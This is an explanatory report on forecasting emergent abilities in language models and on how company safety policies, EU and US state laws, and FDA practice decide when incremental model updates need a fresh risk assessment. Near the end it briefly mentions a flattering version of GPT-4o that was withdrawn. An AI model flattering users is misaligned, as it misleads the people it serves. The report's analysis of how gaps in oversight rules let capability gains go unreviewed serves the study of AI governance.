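When Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities in 2022, they had many examples of scores that stayed flat and then rose sharply. On a test of simple arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero even as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, until the version with 13 billion weights did much better. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made a similar jump at 68 billion weights.

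Flat scores had already misled people. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major change of design.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability mostly come from how researchers score answers. Suppose the correct answer is ten tokens long and a model gets nine of them right. The model scores zero if the whole answer has to match, but nine out of ten if each token is scored separately.

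Their argument starts from the fact that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model gets larger. In their simplified version, a model with N weights gets a token right with probability

$$p(N) = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}},$$

where (N/c)^α is the loss, c is a constant and α is negative. If the tokens are independent, the model gets all ten right with probability p¹⁰, as in the chain model of long tasks. The table shows an invented case in which the smallest model has a loss of 1 and each tenfold increase in size halves the loss.

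| Model size | Loss | Tokens right out of ten | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.7 | 0.005% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 6.1 | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 8.8 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 9.4 | 54% |

On a test of 100 such questions, the two smallest models would probably get no more than one answer fully right, so the ability would seem to appear only in larger models. But the token count rises from the start, so a forecaster could have extrapolated from it.

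Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden jumps became steady improvement. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring. In multiple-choice scoring, a model earns a point only if it gives the right answer the highest probability, so that probability can rise steadily without the model gaining a point.

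Wei and colleagues had raised this possibility but considered it an incomplete explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved while the usual scores stayed near chance, but they could not tell from the loss at what model size those scores would start to rise. A smooth measure is therefore useful for forecasting only if someone also knows how it relates to success at the task.

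Strict scoring is often the right choice. An attacker who gets nine of ten necessary steps right still fails to break in. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, someone could have predicted the ability, but users can still do something with the new model that they could not do with earlier ones.

### Thresholds and luck

Du, Zeng and colleagues replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models with the same loss had similar scores, even when their sizes differed.

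For the exam questions, the researchers also measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option. This measure has no cut-off, but the threshold still appeared. Another continuous measure, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, though Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement does not always mean the model has got better at the task. Their evidence weakens the claim that scoring fully explains the threshold, but doesn't disprove it.

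A known threshold would help forecasters, because loss is much easier to predict than test scores. But researchers discover a threshold only after some model has crossed it. The loss threshold of 2.2 also can't be applied to models that were trained on different text or that split text into tokens differently.

Chance also affects when an ability appears. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits, changing only the random seed, which determines things such as the starting weights. When they tested the models on 40-digit numbers, the results at many sizes fell into two groups: models that could handle the longer numbers and models that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.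 Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so their results could show smooth or sudden improvement depending on the seed. The two groups were still visible when the models were graded with a continuous score.

A change in the training data had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, randomly reset part of each copy in a different way, and retrained them on news text mixed with exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies could not even answer in the right format. With 10%, some could, and with more than 20%, all could. So if two developers each raised the share from 5% to 10%, one might get the ability and the other might not.

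The point in training at which an ability appears also varies. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, using ten training runs with different random seeds for each of five model sizes. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. All the models with 160 or 410 million weights learned it, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at quite different points in training.

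The best possible forecast may therefore be a probability, like a chance of rain. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once can't measure that probability by repeating the run.

### Progress that the test score hides

A model can also make progress internally while its test score stays flat. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, demonstrated this with a small network that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. If they wrap around at 113, 100 + 50 makes 37. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, the network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones, because it had only memorised the answers. Its score on new sums rose much later. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

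Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network does the sums. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle, so that adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. For inputs a and b, it computes

$$\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

for every possible answer c, where ω determines how far each unit turns the circle. The cosine has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer. The network does this for several values of ω, which makes the right answer stand out from the others.

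Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had built at each point in training. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the rotation method, and finally removed the memorised answers. The test score jumped only in the last stage, after the network had built the parts responsible for the new ability. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a later paper on similar networks, explains that memorised answers act as noise that hampers the general method until the network removes them.

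Baherwani and colleagues found something similar in Pythia by studying attention patterns, which determine what earlier text a model draws on at each point. They copied these patterns from the first checkpoint that could do a task into the checkpoint before it, which could not. This gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability, so whatever else the task required was already in place.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seeds, and predicted when each would learn to continue a pattern it had seen earlier in the text. This ability requires a component that tracks the previous token, so he used the formation of that component as the warning sign. The order in which the models formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning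 came 975 steps ahead, about 15% of the training run, which would be about two weeks in a three-month run.

The same warning sign failed in an artificial language where tracking the previous token was useful on its own, giving false alarms in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the ability. A stricter sign that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. This is a single-author study of small models, and Howe limits his claim to named abilities whose internal precursors are already known. Nanda and colleagues likewise found their measures by analyzing a network that had already learned to add. A developer could not use either method to work out what to look for with an unknown ability.

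### Three ways to make a forecast

Developers usually **extrapolate from smaller models** in two steps. First, they fit a curve to the loss of a series of small models and extend it to the size they plan to train. Then they use the predicted loss to estimate how well the large model will do a particular task.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested the first step with a standard formula:

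$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The researchers fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights and used it to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million, about eight times as large. How well this worked depended heavily on how carefully they tuned training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not fit a reliable curve. With 64, the pattern was clear but the forecast was weak. The forecast was accurate only with 256.

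Even careful tuning did not make forecasts reliable beyond roughly a tenfold increase in size. Curves from separate sets of runs agreed near the tested sizes but diverged at larger ones, because forecasts for much larger models depend mostly on E, which is hard to estimate from small models.

The step from loss to a particular ability is less reliable still. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study, also led by Lourie, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They think models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same text. But many small changes alter the text, and then the same loss no longer implies the same abilities. Their method therefore works well for comparing two model designs but poorly for predicting the effects of a new dataset.

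Later training also makes abilities harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can substantially change a model's task scores without any change in pre-training computation. A forecast based only on the size of the pre-training run will miss those changes.

A forecaster can avoid training a new series of models by predicting an ability from scores on other tests. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) did this with the published results of existing models. A model that does well on one test usually does well on related ones, so a few numbers can summarise dozens of scores. The forecaster fits a curve relating these numbers to success on the target task, then uses a new model's scores on the other tests to estimate its result. Ruan and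 colleagues reported that they could use simpler tests, which didn't involve acting as an agent, to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a related method in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, using 71 research and engineering tasks on which agents can keep improving their solutions for hours. They condensed each model's scores on 29 other benchmarks into five numbers, then fitted curves to early results on the tasks. They predicted later results from the first 60% of the agent's computing budget on some tasks and from the first 8 of 12 hours on others.

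The forecasts of the later scores had an average error of 2.31 points out of 100. Assuming that each model would make no further progress gave an error of 3.10. Fitting a curve to each model's own early results, without using the other benchmarks, reduced the error to 2.52, so most of the improvement came from knowing how the model had started. The forecasts also covered a short range, at most 1.7 times as much work as the researchers had already seen. They predicted how much known models would gain from working longer, which is easier than predicting what a future model will do.

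Fine-tuning weaker models can reveal an ability before it would normally appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues took models that did no better than chance on a task and trained them on examples of it. Fine-tuning lowered the model size at which performance rose above chance, and more examples lowered it further. The researchers fitted a curve to these turning points for different amounts of data, then extended it to the case without fine-tuning to estimate how strong an ordinary model must be before it has the ability.

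On four standard tests, this method correctly predicted in some cases whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability. That range is short compared with the roughly 60 times as much computation needed for an eightfold increase in model size, as in Lourie and colleagues' experiment, if the training text grows in proportion.

For a dangerous ability, fine-tuning is more practically useful than a general trend because it shows how little extra training would bring the ability out. A company could fine-tune its current model on exploit writing and see how quickly it learned. But this would create a more dangerous model, and the company would first need to guess which ability to test for and collect examples of it.

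### How trends held up in 2026

Companies and governments rarely rely on such experiments alone. They also extrapolate from the results of past models, which they can do without knowing why the models improve.

AISI tracks how fast models are improving at carrying out security tasks on their own, and in 2026 newer models exceeded its trend. Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in Epoch AI's index, which gives an idea of how large such a surprise can be.

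A few months matter more if the growth rate has changed. Suppose a government expects the length of the tasks that models can complete to double every eight months, and it plans to have defences ready when that length has grown eightfold. The government would expect to have two years to prepare, but if the length actually doubles every four months, it would have only one year. After two years, models would be completing tasks 64 times as long as at the start.

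Anthropic found that its models' improvement had sped up before Mythos Preview, which shows how hard it is to notice such a change in time. The company used a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's ability and a test's difficulty can be compared directly. It used results from about 300 models, then fitted one straight line to its own best models up to a chosen date and another to later ones.

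The resulting speed-up varied widely, from 1.86 to 4.3 times, because there was so little data. Anthropic tried three break points, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the latest break point, the second line depends on a single new model. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

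This measurement was made after the event, but the earlier trend shows what a forecaster would have expected. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, or roughly five months ahead of it. Opus 4.7 scored only one point above the trend, within the margin of error. That doesn't show that the jump was temporary, because Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview and so did not extend the company's best results.

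An error of five months in a general score is not bad for such a simple forecast, but the forecast would have been little help in predicting Mythos Preview's exploits, where the jump was far larger. A general score averages many abilities, so the error in the average can be small even when the error for the ability that matters is very large. Forecasters who want to anticipate exploits need to track exploits, preferably with easier versions of the task that current models can already partly complete.

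### Abilities that nobody has named

All of these methods require somebody to choose which ability to forecast. Wei and colleagues noted that people probably don't know all the tasks that a language model can already do from a few examples, so no list of forecasts could be complete.

Testers can still use general measures such as loss to decide when to search for new abilities. Lourie and colleagues' reasoning suggests that two models with the same training text and the same loss will have roughly the same abilities, including any that nobody has tested. Testers have a reason to search when a model has a much lower loss than its predecessors. They also need to search after a change to the data or to post-training, even if the loss is unchanged, because the same loss then doesn't suggest the same abilities.

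Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be very capable overall. For the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely. That wider use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. The early signs were about general ability, and Anthropic learned how good the model was at hacking by testing it.

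## What do company rules and laws require when a model changes little by little?

A company that updates a model every few weeks can't repeat every test each time. Its own rules, and in some places the law, determine when it has to do a full assessment again. They may require one after a certain amount of added computation or time, a measured gain in ability, or a change judged to be substantial. Whether a series of small updates requires a new assessment often depends on which earlier version the company compares the model with.

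### Added computation

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

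Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model ten times, each time using 5% of the original training computation. Each round is well below the one-third threshold, but the total passes it in the seventh round. A regulator would catch this only by treating the ten rounds as one modification.

The one-third criterion doesn't apply to developers who update their own models. The Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so no number of these updates creates a legally new model. The developer of a very powerful model must still keep the model's risk assessment up to date.

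California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it explicitly requires developers to count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards that total. A model initially trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside the law. If each update used another 2 × 10²⁴, the model would pass the threshold with the sixth update.

Training computation is a poor guide to the effect of small changes, though. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, became much better at coding without further training of its model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, notes that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A rule based only on training computation would miss many such gains.

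### Measured ability and elapsed time

AI companies' early safety policies tried to measure how much a model had improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed this way. A model met this standard if its results on automated tests in risky areas had improved by a factor of four in "effective compute", a unit that works much like the compute-equivalent gain.

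Because the comparison was with the last fully assessed model, small gains could add up. If each update is worth 15% more effective compute, ten updates give

$$1.15^{10} \approx 4.05,$$

so the tenth would trigger an assessment. A comparison with the previous version would show only 15% every time. But the limit was high. After nine updates the model would have gained a factor of 3.5, and the policy required no further testing below the limit. The measure also averaged over several areas, so one dangerous skill could improve much faster than the average.

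Anthropic therefore added a second trigger, which applied once a model had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in bringing out its abilities, such as better prompts and harnesses. It used calendar time because it had no precise way to measure their effect. A trigger based on time applies even if nobody has noticed a change, but it doesn't apply any sooner when updates come quickly.

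The original interval between evaluations was three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its public history of the policy that one round finished three days late because the teams were improving their methods. The company extended the interval in October 2024 to avoid rushed testing.

Other companies also started with numerical triggers for evaluations. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for evaluations at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. All three companies later replaced these triggers with broader wording.

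The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and includes the results of capability evaluations. Between reports, Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis if it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly".

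The regular report helps catch gradual change because it is due even if no update has looked important. The trigger that applies between reports is less effective at catching small changes. An analysis in a system card counts as public, so each release can reset the baseline for judging significance. A series of modest gains might then never count as significant, although each system card would at least describe the model's risks.

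The same policy has one threshold for the total rate of progress, however many changes contributed to it. Anthropic would count it as crossed if AI abilities improved twice as fast as in the fastest earlier period in which AI gave little help, if automated research plausibly explained much of the increase, and if the trend seemed likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times better, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring about an 81-fold gain. Such a speedup would be hard to measure, since Anthropic could give only a wide range for how much its progress had sped up before Mythos Preview.

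### When is a change substantial?

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every new frontier model (one of the company's most advanced) that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If OpenAI has already found that a model is below its "High" risk threshold, a fine-tuned version normally needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly.

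This leaves a gap, because OpenAI may need to test an update to find out whether it produced an unexpected gain. The framework partly closes the gap with automated tests that are practical to run on frequent releases and with occasional deeper studies. It also covers significant new features and other changes in how people can use a model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the wording on updates may change.

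Under a similar test in Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company would reassess a later version of a model if that version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. A reviewer who compared each version only with the one before could easily conclude that none needed reassessment.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act, puts more weight on the original reasons for accepting a risk. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies the code, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for example because further post-training has changed the model's abilities. This wording can cover ten small changes as well as one large one, provided the company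 checks their combined effect.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if:

- the model's abilities haven't materially changed since the last update of the report
- a more capable model is due in less than a month
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

The first exception correctly uses the last report, rather than the last version of the model, as its baseline. Between these decisions, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but doesn't promise to do so every time.

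California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define the phrase with a number, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose, but its rules on model reports don't give a measurable limit for "material" changes.

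A vague standard is hard to enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. The scores reflect companies' written commitments at the time, so their actual practices may be better or worse.

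New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, so New York will probably face the same question about what counts as a substantial change.

### How regulators handle updates to medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with this problem for much longer. Many medical devices need its clearance before they go on sale, and the manufacturer must apply again if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the last one the agency cleared, considering all the changes since then. If they make several changes at once, they should assess each one separately and all of them together.

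A manufacturer can therefore make small changes for years without a new application, but it keeps comparing the device with the last version the FDA cleared. When the FDA clears an updated device, that device becomes the new baseline, and the agency has by then examined the accumulated change. An AI company that compares each version only with the one before it may never examine the accumulated change.

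For software that will change often, the manufacturer can ask for approval of the changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. FDA guidance recommends that the manufacturer assess the changes individually and cumulatively, including how one might affect another. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release the changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

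Suppose a program detects strokes on brain scans. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as accuracy stays above a fixed level for each group of patients. Teaching the program to detect tumours would fall outside the plan and probably need a new application.

This kind of advance approval would be harder to use for a chatbot. A stroke detector has a stated purpose, so it is fairly easy to tell when a change goes beyond it, but a general-purpose model may gain abilities in almost any field. A developer also can't list an ability in a plan if nobody expects it. Comparing each update with the last approved version doesn't require predicting new abilities, and AI developers could adopt it without a system of government approval.

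### Ten small updates under three rules

Suppose a company fully assesses a chatbot and then releases one update a month for ten months. None of the updates is aimed at hacking, but each adds 15% to the model's effective compute and makes the model 1.3 times as likely to succeed on a test of exploit writing. Over the ten updates, the success rate rises from 2% to 28%.

Suppose also that reviewers would call a doubling of the success rate material. No single update comes close to that, so a company that compared each version with the previous one would never raise an alarm. The table shows when three of the rules would lead to a full review. (The FDA doesn't regulate ordinary chatbots, so the last row only borrows its method of comparison.)

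| Rule | First full review | Exploit success by then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 policy | Sixth update, because six months have passed | 9.7% |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Third update if the company tracks the total, otherwise probably the sixth | 4.4% or 9.7% |
| Comparison with the last cleared version, as for medical software | Third update | 4.4% |

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the next full review would not be due until month twelve. By the tenth update, the success rate would have nearly tripled again without a full review. The FDA's method would lead to further reviews at the sixth and ninth updates, because the rate more than doubles every three updates.

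If the company released the same ten updates in ten weeks, it would finish before any six-month deadline. Anthropic's effective-compute trigger would apply only at the tenth update, when the exploit success rate had already reached 28%. Even then, the trigger might be missed, because the company planned to track effective compute mainly during pre-training and might not be able to measure the gain from post-training. OpenAI's older limit of a doubling would have applied at the fifth update, when the success rate was 7.4%.

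All of this assumes that the company has an exploit test. Without one, nobody would see that the success rate had doubled, so the FDA's method might not trigger a review. The six-month deadline still would, which makes fixed deadlines especially useful for abilities that nobody expects. The review would have to include a search for unfamiliar abilities, however, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

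### How often should a developer repeat the full assessment?

Assessing a model more often can make each assessment worse. Anthropic found that the three-month interval between assessments led teams to put frequent testing ahead of more thorough tests and better methods. Its review also found that some of the evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. A company that rushes an assessment may miss an ability that it would have found with more time.

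Full reviews also delay improvements. Anthropic aimed to finish comprehensive testing and the decision that followed within about a month. If OpenAI had needed a month-long assessment before it could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o, users would have had that version for much longer. To allow for urgent repairs, the FDA generally doesn't require manufacturers to get a new clearance for a change that only strengthens a device's security or only restores the device to its last cleared specification.

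False alarms are another drawback. Suppose a company runs 20 separate risk tests on every update, and each test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. A harmless update then has a 64% chance of setting off at least one alarm, and ten such updates would produce about ten false alarms. Staff investigating them may start to take alarms less seriously.

Some developers may prefer to watch how a model behaves in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes close monitoring during internal use and protection against misuse after release. Monitoring can reveal an ability between assessments, but only if somebody uses that ability. It also takes extra computation, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

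These are good arguments against a full assessment of every update, but they are much weaker against a periodic review of the total change. In the false-alarm example, one review after ten updates would produce about one false alarm instead of ten. A developer could run quick tests that compare each update with the last fully assessed version. It could then do a full assessment when the total gain passes a limit or a fixed period ends. It could still release urgent fixes immediately and include them in the next review.

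This is close to Anthropic's 2025 rule, though a lower limit would catch rapid updates sooner. Whether companies should commit to a number at all is harder to decide. Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than necessary. A number can also encourage a company to stay just below it. But without one, outsiders have little basis for disputing a company's view that ten updates did not add up to a significant gain.

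Anthropic's current policy leaves most of these judgements to the company. It requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for a review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the "highly capable" standard a very high bar. Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions an independent check of whether it followed its main procedures, but this doesn't cover whether its conclusions about risk were right.
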